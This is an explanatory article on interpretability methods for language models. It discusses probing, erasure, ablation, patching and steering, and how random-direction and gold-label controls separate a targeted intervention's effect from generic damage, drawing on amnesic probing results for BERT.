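# Telling the effect of a targeted intervention from the effect of disturbing a language model's representations

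## What does a fall in performance after an intervention seem to show?

A language model turns each token of text, a word or a fragment of one, into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers and uses the result to predict a word. To study what the vectors hold and how the model uses them, interpretability researchers often remove or alter a property in the vectors, such as a word's part of speech, let the model finish its computation, and measure how much worse its predictions become. If the predictions get worse, the researchers conclude that the model relied on the property. But almost any change to the vectors can make the predictions worse, even one unrelated to the property. The experiment therefore needs a control to tell whether the drop came from changing the property or from disturbing the vectors, much as a drug trial needs a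 placebo.

### Representations and probes

A token's representation is the vector that a model holds for it at a given layer. Papers also call it an embedding, a hidden state or an activation. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP block, a small network that processes each token's vector separately. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) adopts the common picture of a "residual stream", in which every head and every block reads from a shared channel and adds its output back. A change to the vector at an early layer can therefore reach every later component.

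A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's representations. A researcher building a probe for tense collects representations of sentences whose tense is known, trains the classifier on them, and tests it on new sentences. High accuracy shows that tense can be predicted from the representations, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, explains that this is because the researcher trains the probe separately from the model, and the probe's score is not connected to the model's own task. The score therefore establishes only a correlation between the representation and the property.

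Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested a case in which a property could not have helped the model with its task. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish one answer from another. A probe still read tense from the simplest of these models with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for a model trained on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs and 50% by chance. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors. When training started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy for that type of model dropped to about 60%. The models were small and older than transformers, but a single clear case is enough to show that a probe can read a property from a model that does not use it.

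### Ways of intervening

To find out whether a language model uses a property that its representations encode, researchers change a representation while the model runs and watch the output. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) describes the general procedure. The researcher takes the representation at one layer and edits it so that it no longer encodes the property, or encodes a different value of it. The researcher then feeds the edited vector into the next layer and compares the new predictions with the old ones.

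Erasure makes a property unreadable, usually by projection. Suppose that a probe reads the property along a direction w, a vector of length one. The erased representation is

h' = h − (w·h)w

The dot product w·h measures how far h extends along w, and the formula subtracts that amount of w from h. For h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), the dot product is 3×1 + 4×0 = 3, so h' = (3, 4) − 3×(1, 0) = (0, 4). A probe that measures along w now gets zero for every token. The subtraction also shortens the vector from length 5 to length 4 and removes anything else that the first coordinate carried.

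One projection is often not enough, because several directions can each encode part of the same property. *Null It Out* (2020) therefore trains a linear probe, projects out the directions it uses, and repeats with a new probe until no linear probe succeeds. This procedure, called iterative nullspace projection (INLP), can delete many directions. *LEACE* (2023) achieves linear erasure with a single formula. It finds the smallest change that leaves zero covariance between the representation and the property. For a two-valued property, this means that both groups end up with the same average vector. In that case, according to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), LEACE removes at most one direction in coordinates rescaled to have equal variance and no correlation. Both methods remove only linear traces of the property.

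Ablation replaces the output of a model component, such as an attention head, with zeros, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that zero is an arbitrary value that can push the model far from its usual states. An average, or a value from another input, stays closer to those states and deletes only the information that varies across the data. If every input is an English question, the average still encodes that the input is an English question, but not which one.

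When the replacement comes from a second input chosen for the purpose, the operation is called patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Such an experiment takes three passes through the model (*PatchLens*, 2026): one for each prompt, and a third that runs one prompt with a single activation copied from the other. If copying an activation from the Louvre prompt into the Colosseum prompt moves the answer from Rome towards Paris, that activation carried information about the landmark. The two prompts share a language and sentence form, so the patch leaves information about those intact, whereas zeroing the same activation would erase everything in it. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would test for information about the language instead.

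Steering adds a vector to the representation. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) uses a common method, which starts with pairs of examples that do and do not show a behaviour such as sycophancy. The differences between their representations are averaged to get a vector v, which is rescaled to a standard length. A multiple of v is then added to the representation x while the model runs: x' = x + αv, where α sets the sign and strength. Raj mainly measures the shift in behaviour, which is how much probability the model gives to the sycophantic answer, and treats lost accuracy on general benchmarks as a side effect to be limited. That side effect is the relevant result for studying performance loss, because it shows that a vector built to change one behaviour can lower scores on unrelated questions. The loss can be small. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*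 (2026) cites earlier work in which steering at strengths of +1 and −1 lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by only a couple of percentage points. Steering also overlaps with erasure. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that steering used to delete a concept is a special case of LEACE when the representations have zero mean and uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance.

### Measuring the damage

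Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's top answer is right. It is what users care about, but it is blind to any change that leaves the top answer in place. The log-probability of the right answer registers smaller changes, since it falls whenever the model becomes less confident in that answer. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares the whole set of output probabilities before and after the intervention. If p(v) is the probability of word v before and q(v) its probability after, then

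KL = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

and the result is zero only when nothing has moved. The three measures can disagree. Take a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and, for simplicity, has only three words to choose from. The figures are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| | Paris | Rome | Lyon | Top answer right? | Fall in log-probability of "Paris" | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
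| Before | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | yes | – | – |
| Intervention A | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | yes | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Intervention B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | yes | 0 | 0.22 |
| Intervention C | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | no | 1.10 | 0.40 |

Only intervention C changes accuracy. Intervention B does no harm to the right answer, but it changes the output more than intervention A does, as measured by KL divergence. KL divergence therefore measures disturbance rather than harm, and it would also rise if an intervention improved the model.

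### From a fall in performance to a claim about use

When removing property Z hurts performance on task T, researchers usually infer that the model used Z for T. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), who made the experiment popular in *Amnesic Probing*, start from the converse, that if a model uses Z for T, then removing Z should hurt T. It follows that if a thorough removal does no harm, the model probably did not need Z. Inferring that the model used Z because removing it hurt T reverses the conditional, and is justified only if nothing else about the intervention could have caused the fall. Elazar and colleagues warn that any modification of a representation may lower performance, whether or not it removes something the task requires.

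It helps to write the observed fall as a sum:

observed fall = loss of Z + loss of other information removed with Z + reaction to an unfamiliar vector

Only the loss of Z bears on the claim. Removing Z also removes other information, because properties share directions and correlate with one another. For instance, a word's grammatical role is correlated with its position in the sentence, so erasing the role also erases some information about position. Canby and colleagues call this collateral damage to non-targeted properties. Performance can also fall because the edited vector is unfamiliar. Later layers learned to process the representations that earlier layers normally produce. An edited vector may be unlike any of these, or off-distribution, and the later layers may handle it badly even if it still contains everything the task needs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions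 on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often produce such vectors. For steering, *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that reliability decays steadily as the added vector pushes the representation further from the normal range.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) draws the distinction closest to this split in the literature. Overwriting a component's output can do harm by deletion, which removes information about the input, and by what Li and Janson call spoofing, which introduces false information. Spoofing may make the model treat the input as a different one, or the inserted value may conflict with information from other components. To separate the two kinds of harm, Li and Janson searched for the constant value that does the least harm when it replaces the component's output. No constant carries any information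 about the input, so if zero does more harm than the best constant, the extra harm must come from spoofing.

Li and Janson tried this on GPT-2-small, an early language model, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median component, the damage under the best constant was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation, and 17.7% of that under replacement with a value from a random other input. So nearly nine-tenths of the damage zero ablation did to a typical component's measured performance was an effect of the zero itself. This is one task on one small model, and it concerns whole components rather than directions. Li and Janson's deletion also removes Z together with everything else the component carried. Still, the results make it hard to treat the reaction to an odd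 value as a minor correction.

A control experiment estimates the two unwanted terms together. The researcher makes the same kind of change without aiming it at Z, for example by projecting out an equal number of random directions or by ablating an equal number of random heads, and subtracts the resulting fall from the fall after the targeted intervention. Li and Subramani do this for circuits, the sets of components that supposedly carry out a task. Removing any set of components reduces a network's capacity, they argue, so some loss is to be expected even from irrelevant ones. Their measure of a circuit's importance is

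necessity = (accuracy after control ablation − accuracy after circuit ablation) / accuracy of the intact model

Suppose a model scores 80% when intact, 40% without its circuit, and 60% without a random set of components of the same size. The raw fall is half of the original accuracy, but necessity is (60 − 40)/80, or a quarter.

This subtraction requires two assumptions. One is that the control causes the same generic damage, meaning damage unrelated to Z, as the targeted intervention. Matching the number of components does not guarantee this. In one of Li and Subramani's models, Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks make up only about 4% of the components but up to 41% of a circuit. A random set matched only in size would have consisted almost entirely of attention heads, so they also matched the mix of component types. The same problem can arise with erasure, where it is harder to see. Erasing random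 directions removes some information, but does not target the information that correlates with Z, and those directions may carry less of the representation's content to begin with. The subtraction attributes to Z any generic damage that the control does not reproduce.

The other assumption is that the parts of the fall roughly add up. Whether they do depends on the unit of measurement. Heimersheim and Nanda report that most patching effects add in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, while accuracy jumps at thresholds. Suppose the right answer to a question leads by 3 logits, and a targeted intervention reduces the lead by 2 through generic damage and by another 2 through removing Z. The control does only the generic damage, so the right answer still leads by 1, but under the targeted intervention it falls behind by 1 and the model gets the question wrong. When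 the two are compared by accuracy, the whole loss is attributed to Z, although half of it was generic. If the lead had been only 1 logit, the control alone would have made the answer wrong, and the same subtraction would have shown no effect of Z. Measured in logits, the difference is 2 in both cases.

Even in logits, subtracting the control's fall from the intervention's can give the wrong answer, because models partly compensate for damage. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup" heads that take over when a researcher disables the head that normally performs a task. They cite a case in which the backup restored about 0.7 of the lost effect, so the measured fall was only about 0.3 of the head's ordinary contribution. A control that disables unimportant heads triggers no such compensation, so the subtraction can make a real effect disappear.

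## Why does changing a representation do damage unrelated to the target?

The two kinds of unrelated damage, the reaction to an unfamiliar vector and the loss of other information, can occur separately. Adding the same large vector to every representation deletes no information, because subtracting it would restore the originals, but later layers may handle the result badly. Replacing a whole representation with one from another input gives later layers an ordinary vector but removes everything the original encoded about its own input.

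### Vectors the model never produces

An edited vector can be unfamiliar even when every number in it is familiar. Grant and colleagues prove this for a patch that copies one coordinate from one representation into another. Suppose that the natural representations for some class of inputs have two coordinates and fill a disc of radius r. Pick two points on the edge of the disc, with positions measured from its centre:

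source = (r, 0), target = (0, r)

The patch gives the target the source's first coordinate, so the target becomes (r, r). By Pythagoras' theorem, it is now √(r² + r²) = r√2 from the centre, about 41% further out than the edge. Similarly, changing one value in a table of people's heights and weights can pair an adult's height with a toddler's weight, a combination no person has even though each number is ordinary on its own.

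Those two points are the worst case. If the source and target are drawn uniformly at random from the disc, the chance that the patched point lands outside it is 1/2 − 4/π², or a little over 9%. The proof therefore guarantees that a large enough set of patches will include an off-distribution vector, but not that every patch will produce one.

The result extends to any number of coordinates. Patching is certain to stay within the natural region only if every combination of naturally occurring coordinate values also occurs naturally. Any such combination can be built by copying in one coordinate at a time, each from an input that has the desired value, so if no patch leaves the region, the combination must lie in it. The condition fails when coordinates constrain one another. Among convex regions, which have no dents or holes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet it.

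Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common methods move the representations of real models:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average representations of two conditions, much as steering does. They tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 100 contexts and four token positions.
- A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a representation as a combination of a few learned features. The intervention replaces each vector with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction. They tested 2,000 vectors from the same model.
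- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a rotation of the representation space, chosen so that swapping some of the rotated coordinates between two inputs changes the model's answer as a hypothesis predicts. They tested 1,000 vectors from a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters.

Grant and colleagues measured the ordinary distance between each edited vector and the natural vector it was supposed to imitate. They also measured the earth mover's distance, which treats two sets of vectors as piles of earth and finds the least average distance the earth must travel to turn one pile into the other. Two samples of natural vectors also differ a little, so they used the distance between two such samples as a baseline. For all three methods, the edited vectors were farther from the natural ones than this baseline.

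These measurements show displacement, not performance loss, and the edits often produced the intended answers. Some of the displacement was unnecessary. When Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS that pulled edited vectors towards natural ones with the same values, the earth mover's distance fell and the swaps still worked as often. In a small artificial network, using only the penalty cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 while the success rate stayed above 99%. Across 30 training runs in that setting, rotations that produced more displacement worked less well on classes they had not been trained on, and displacement accounted for 73% of the variation in success.

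### When an unfamiliar vector does harm

Some changes to a representation have no effect on later layers. If the next layer multiplies the representation h by a matrix W, and v is a vector for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, however large v is. Such vectors form the null space of W. A layer's output may also depend only on the sign of a coordinate. Changing that coordinate from 0.2 to 5 then has no effect, even if 5 never occurs naturally alongside the values of the other coordinates. Grant and colleagues call this kind of divergence harmless.

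They call divergence pernicious when it activates parts of the network that stay silent on natural inputs, or when it causes changes in behaviour that appear only in some contexts. They construct a small network that takes a representation with four coordinates, computes three units, and answers A if the units add up to more than zero and B otherwise:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

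unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

Each class has two natural examples. The average A example minus the average B example is d = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and mean-difference patching adds d to each B example.

| Representation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ = (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| A₂ = (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
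| B₁ = (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B₂ = (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B₁ + d = (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| B₂ + d = (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |

Both edits change the answer to A, but the edit to B₁ does so only through unit 3, which is zero for every natural example. The network therefore never recognises A through unit 3 on natural examples, though the experiment makes it appear to. Grant and colleagues add that the answer reverts if one moves the edited vector to the nearest point between A₁ and A₂. This is weaker evidence than the activity of unit 3, because the nearest point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is not a natural representation either. It is also the same for both edited vectors, so the move undoes the change that went through the ordinary unit 1 as well.

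In this example, the edit produces the answer the researcher wanted. In an erasure experiment, a normally inactive unit could just as easily add support for a wrong answer, and the researcher would record a performance loss.

The harm may not appear on the inputs a researcher tests. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, C, and a context signal that supports C. After the edit to B₁, unit 3 supports C as well as A. The network still answers A when the context signal is below 0.75, but it answers C when the signal is higher. Without the edit, no signal below 1 would produce C. An evaluation set with only context signals below 0.75 would therefore show no harm.

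Whether a divergence is harmful also depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support. It is true that adding d makes this network answer A, whichever unit is responsible, but it does not follow from the edit to B₁ that the network normally uses the features d changes to tell A from B. Likewise, a change in the null space of W cannot affect a claim about the layer's total output, but it can mislead someone studying the contributions of individual weights. A claim that a model uses a property is about its ordinary processing, so any performance loss from normally inactive parts of the network counts as generic damage.

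Grant and colleagues propose an approximate test of whether an edited vector's divergence from natural vectors is harmless. The researcher fits a flat surface through the natural vectors nearest to the edited one, then splits the edited vector into a point on that surface and a remainder. Next, the researcher adds only the remainder to a range of natural vectors. If the outputs stay the same, the remainder is probably harmless. The test can miss harm that depends on context, because no evaluation set covers every context.

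### The dispute over subspace patching

Normally silent directions are a particular risk when a researcher searches for the direction with the largest effect on the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

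The output ignores h₁, the "disconnected" unit. The output would respond to h₂, the "dormant" unit, but h₂ is always zero. Only h₃ carries x to the output. For x = 1, the hidden vector is h = (1, 0, 1). Suppose we patch in the value from x = 5 along the direction midway between h₁ and h₂, which is (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The two inputs differ along this direction only because h₁ differs, but the patch spreads the difference over both units. The hidden vector becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2×2 + 1 = 5. Copying h₃ from x = 5 would give the same output, but this patch leaves h₃ unchanged. No input produces (3, 2, 1), because every natural vector has the form (x, 0, x).

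Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2-small on the task that Li and Janson used, in which the model must end a sentence with whichever of two names has appeared only once. They used DAS to find a direction in the layer 8 MLP block that seemed to encode which name came first, although earlier work had found that this block contributes little to the task. For comparison, they found another direction in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows the percentage of the correct name's logit lead that each patch removed. A value above 100% means the wrong name took the lead on average.

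| What the patch replaced | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole vector at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP block, removing the part of the direction that the block's output weights ignore eliminates most of the effect. Replacing the block's whole vector even shifts the output slightly toward the right name. In the residual stream, where "disconnected" means ignored by the three attention heads that contribute most to the model's choice of name, all three patches have similar effects. Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an interpretability illusion. They found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so the effect does not depend on anything the block learned.

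Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion" and regard the results as ordinary facts about the geometry of representations. They argue that removing the disconnected part of a direction would disqualify good explanations too. In the three-unit network, they apply the test to h₃, which carries the signal. The output weights respond only to the (0, 0.4, 0.2) part of this direction, and patching with that vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8.

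The output of 1.8 depends on the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues define a patch by a vector of length one, and when (0, 0.4, 0.2) is rescaled to that length, the output is 5 and h₃ passes the test. But the misleading direction then also gives 5 and passes, because its connected part also points along (0, 2, 1), the only direction that affects this network's output. Without rescaling, both fail, with outputs of 1.8 and 2.6. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test cannot separate good from bad directions in this network, though not for the reason they give. In GPT-2-small, the block's output weights respond to 768 dimensions, so the test's result is not fixed in advance.

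Wu and colleagues also note that the MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. They argue that a measure based on logits can exaggerate the effect: if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, half of its lead is gone, but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, and that three with effects of this size would reverse the answer. The criticism is stronger for another experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues patched facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it may only force one particular answer. They avoided this flaw in the name experiment by testing on new names and sentence templates.

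The dispute is partly about words, since Makelov and colleagues concede that the block might contain two real signals that normally cancel. For measuring performance loss, the experiment with random weights matters more than the label. It shows that a search for the most effective direction can succeed even where the model has stored nothing, so the search's result should be compared with a direction found by an equally thorough search in such a place.

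### Removing other information along with the target

An erasure can also remove the wrong information, even if later layers process the edited vectors normally. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) show in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this is likely when the erasure relies on a probe and the target property is correlated with something the task requires. They prove that a probe may use other features even when the property has its own coordinates and those coordinates predict it perfectly.

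Their proof concerns a linear probe that maximises the margin, the distance between its boundary and the nearest training examples. Probes trained with the usual logistic loss approach the same boundary if training continues for long enough. Suppose that each person's representation has two coordinates, one for profession and one for gender, and that the sign of each coordinate gives the right answer. These figures are invented:

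| Group | Share of people | Before erasure (profession, gender) | After erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, profession X | 45% | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Women, profession Y | 5% | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Men, profession Y | 45% | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Men, profession X | 5% | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

A probe that uses only the gender coordinate classifies everyone correctly with a margin of 1, while a probe along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 does so with a margin of √2. The examples closest to the first probe's boundary are women in profession X and men in profession Y, and using profession as well moves them further from the boundary. Training therefore favours the diagonal, even though it is no more accurate.

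The first round of INLP would project out the diagonal. Before the projection, a profession classifier that uses only the sign of the profession coordinate is always right. Afterward, that coordinate is zero for 90% of people, so the classifier's accuracy on them falls to chance and its overall accuracy falls from 100% to 55%. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the classifier had relied on gender. The projection also mixes the two features. A woman at (1, 3) would move to (−1, 1), and the classifier would get her profession wrong because of her gender. In this example, a second round of INLP would remove the one remaining direction and leave every vector at zero.

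Kumar and colleagues tested the prediction on three tasks with RoBERTa, a transformer language model. One classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the property to erase was the presence of negation words. For judging whether a tweet mentions another user, the property was the author's gender, and for judging whether a tweet is positive or negative, it was the author's race. In a fourth, artificial task, which used simple word vectors, the classifier judged whether a text contained a number word, and the property to erase was the text's length. Kumar and colleagues trained each classifier on examples that all had the same value of the property, so that it would not use that property. They then applied INLP with the classifier frozen and varied how often the property's label agreed with the task's label, from 50% (no correlation) upwards.

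Erasing a property that the classifier does not use should not change its accuracy. On the contradiction task, accuracy fell to chance at every level of correlation except 50%. On the two Twitter tasks, it fell below 60% when the labels were correlated. On the artificial task, it eventually fell to chance at every level, including 50%, but it fell faster when the correlation was stronger. Many rounds of projection can evidently destroy a representation even without correlation, which is consistent with Kumar and colleagues' proof that INLP can shrink the vectors towards zero. But the number of rounds was the same at every level, so the faster collapse must come from the correlation. Kumar and colleagues conclude that amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues' method, would wrongly indicate that these classifiers used the erased property.

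Stopping INLP early does not solve the problem. On the artificial task, with labels that agreed 80% of the time, accuracy began to drop after about seven rounds. By then, INLP had made the classifier depend on text length, the property it was supposed to remove. Changing a text's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the erasure.

The proof does not cover LEACE, which does not train a probe, but even a better method cannot avoid all of the loss. In the invented example, the average profession value is 0.8 for women and −0.8 for men. LEACE gives both groups the same average vector, so it has to change the profession coordinate. When a feature that the task requires also predicts the target property, no method can make the property unreadable without changing that feature.

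### Why the two kinds of damage need different controls

A random control can estimate the reaction to unfamiliar vectors, because projecting out random directions also creates new combinations of values. Matching the disturbance is hard when later layers respond more strongly along some directions than others. Even a well-matched random control gives little information about collateral removal. In a representation with 768 coordinates, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.04 with any given direction, so the control leaves profession almost intact. Subtracting the control's effect therefore leaves most of the effect of losing profession in the result, where it still looks like reliance on gender.

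Keeping the edited vectors close to natural ones has the same limitation. It avoids unfamiliar vectors, but a natural vector can still lack the information the task requires, as it does when it comes from another input.

To detect collateral removal, a researcher has to check what else the erasure removed, or break the correlation before training the probe. If the data were balanced, so that men and women were equally common in each profession at every distance from the boundary, using profession would not help the probe in the example. Kumar and colleagues' frozen classifiers offer another control. They never used the property, so any fall in their accuracy is generic damage, whether from unfamiliar vectors or from lost information. Subtracting the fall under a well-matched random control would give a rough estimate of the part due to collateral removal. This works only when the researcher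 can train a classifier known to ignore the property, and such a version rarely exists for a pretrained language model predicting ordinary text.

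## What did the first random-direction control find?

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *When Bert Forgets How To POS*, the preprint that became *Amnesic Probing*, compared erasing a property with erasing an equal number of random directions. They used BERT, which predicts a word from the words on both sides of it and has representations with 768 coordinates. In the main experiments, they erased each property from the last layer's representations and passed the result to the unchanged output layer, which scores every word in the vocabulary by its dot product with the representation. They ran these experiments in both an unmasked and a masked setting. In the unmasked setting, the input includes the word to be predicted, and BERT gets 94% of words right before any erasure. In the masked setting, a mask symbol replaces that word, and BERT gets 57% right.

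The experiments covered six properties of single words. The dependency label, which has 41 values, gives a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object. Coarse part of speech has 12 values, such as noun and verb, and fine part of speech has 45. The named-entity label, which has 19 values, marks names such as those of people and places. Phrase start and phrase end mark whether a word begins or ends a phrase.

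### How INLP came to remove 738 directions

Elazar and colleagues erased each property with iterative nullspace projection. For dependency labels, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the representation h. The classifier is a matrix W with 41 rows, one for each label, and each label's score is the dot product of its row with h.
2. Subtract from every h whatever lies in the space spanned by the 41 rows. The new vector h' satisfies Wh' = 0, so the classifier can no longer tell any token from any other.
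3. Train a new classifier on the new vectors, and project again.
4. Stop when a new classifier scores within one percentage point of always guessing the most common label, which is right 11.44% of the time.

The later classifiers find new directions because they train only on what the earlier projections left. *Null It Out* proves this for a two-valued property. Training changes the classifier's weights by adding multiples of the input vectors, so if the weights start at zero and no input has a component along the removed direction, the trained weights cannot have one either.

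Each round can remove as many directions as the property has labels, even if few of those directions carry useful information. In the unmasked setting, INLP ran for 18 rounds on the 41 dependency labels and removed 738 of the space's 768 dimensions. One more round would have brought the total to 779, more than the space contains. A two-valued property needs only one direction per round, so in the masked setting INLP removed 35 directions for phrase start and 52 for phrase end.

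*Null It Out* also proves that each step, which projects out one direction, changes the distance between two vectors by no more than their difference along that direction. But this guarantee covers only a single direction, and hundreds of small changes can together remove nearly everything the vectors encode. *Null It Out* points out that multiplying every vector by zero would also remove the property, and Kumar and colleagues proved that INLP can move towards that extreme.

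### What each control can rule out

For the random control, Elazar and colleagues projected out as many random directions as INLP had projected out. If accuracy is higher after this control than after INLP, they conclude that INLP removed directions important to the task. If accuracy falls about as far as it did after INLP, they conclude that the property is not significant for the task.

The comparison can show that the number of directions removed doesn't explain the whole fall, but it can't detect the loss of correlated information. The conclusion drawn from a similar fall is also too strong, because two interventions can do equal damage when both destroy almost everything.

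Elazar and colleagues designed their gold-label control to detect the removal of information correlated with the property. They gave each value of the property its own randomly initialized 32-number vector and attached the correct vector to each erased representation. They then retrained the output layer and the label vectors while the rest of BERT stayed frozen. If accuracy returns to its original level, the loss of the property is enough to account for the damage; otherwise, INLP removed something the label cannot replace.

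A full recovery does not prove that INLP removed only the property. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that INLP may also have removed unrelated information that the model can compensate for once it has the label. Retraining also complicates the result, because the new output layer may learn to use information that remained in the erased vectors but that the old layer could not use.

### The unmasked results

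Removing random directions caused almost as large a fall as INLP for dependency labels, about half as large for fine part of speech, and about a seventh as large for coarse part of speech and named entities. The last column of the table gives these ratios.

| Property | Intact accuracy (%) | After random removal (%) | After INLP (%) | Share of fall reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 94.12 | 12.31 | 7.05 | 81.8 of 87.1 points (94%) |
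| Fine part of speech | 94.12 | 56.47 | 12.31 | 37.7 of 81.8 points (46%) |
| Coarse part of speech | 94.12 | 89.65 | 61.92 | 4.5 of 32.2 points (14%) |
| Named entity | 94.00 | 92.56 | 83.14 | 1.4 of 10.9 points (13%) |
| Phrase start | 94.00 | 93.75 | 94.21 | no fall after INLP |
| Phrase end | 94.00 | 93.86 | 94.32 | no fall after INLP |

KL divergence gave a similar ordering. Removing random directions produced 95% as much divergence as INLP for dependency labels, 60% for fine part of speech, 11% for coarse part of speech and 6% for named entities.

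The phrase markers are the clearest case of a property that a probe can detect but whose removal doesn't hurt word prediction. A probe identified phrase starts with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common value, yet erasing this information raised word-prediction accuracy by 0.21 points. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the amnesic result (rank correlation 0.085), but six properties are too few to establish that no relationship exists.

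BERT does not need phrase boundaries at the last layer, but Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may process them. In the masked setting, erasing phrase starts at layers 5 and 7 and phrase ends at layer 6 had the largest effects relative to the random control. One problem with erasing a property earlier is that later layers can rebuild it. After Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from any of the first seven layers in the unmasked setting, probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below their usual accuracy. INLP leaves nonlinear traces that could help later layers rebuild the property. In *Null It Out*, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from word vectors fell from 100% to 49% after INLP, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85%.

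### Why random removal did so much damage

The damage from random removal depends on how much of the space it deletes. Choose d perpendicular directions at random in a d-dimensional space. The squared length of a vector h is the sum of its squared components along them:

‖h‖² = (u₁·h)² + (u₂·h)² + … + (u_d·h)²

Because the directions are chosen at random, each accounts on average for 1/d of a vector's squared length, and removing k of them removes k/d on average. For dependency labels, that share is 738/768, or 96%. The share varies little from draw to draw because the space has so many dimensions, and a given vector will nearly always lose between 94% and 98% of its squared length. The remaining length is √(1 − k/d) of the original, or about 20%.

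This remaining fraction is also the cosine similarity between the old vector and the new one, so the formula can be checked against measured cosines. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, measured cosines of 0.97, 0.83 and 0.19 after removing 41, 240 and 738 random directions from BERT's representations. The formula gives 0.97, 0.83 and 0.20.

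Shortening a vector does not by itself change the model's answer. If the output layer used only dot products, halving a representation would halve every word's score and leave their order intact. But a random projection removes a different share of each word's score. On average, the right word's lead over a rival shrinks to (d − k)/d of its original size, while the random error in that lead has a typical size proportional to √(k(d − k)/d³). Dividing the first by the second gives

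surviving lead / random error ∝ √(d(d − k)/k)

At 675 directions this ratio is a quarter of what it is at 240, and at 738 it is about a seventh. Because the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of rival words, an error then becomes much more likely to put one of them ahead. Accuracy should therefore hold up for the first few hundred random directions and collapse towards the end.

The masked results follow this pattern. Elazar and colleagues list the number of directions for each property in this setting. The intact model's accuracy was 56.98% for the first three properties in the table and 57.71% for the others.

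| Property | Directions removed | Expected share of squared length removed at random | Fall after random removal (points) | Fall after INLP (points) | Accuracy with gold labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 820 | 100% | 52.31 | 52.31 | 20.35 |
| Fine part of speech | 675 | 88% | 32.29 | 50.97 | 52.69 |
| Coarse part of speech | 240 | 31% | 2.43 | 23.70 | 59.79 |
| Named entity | 95 | 12% | 0.83 | 9.32 | 58.71 |
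| Phrase end | 52 | 7% | 0.44 | 1.52 | 59.00 |
| Phrase start | 35 | 5% | 0.25 | 0.82 | 59.10 |

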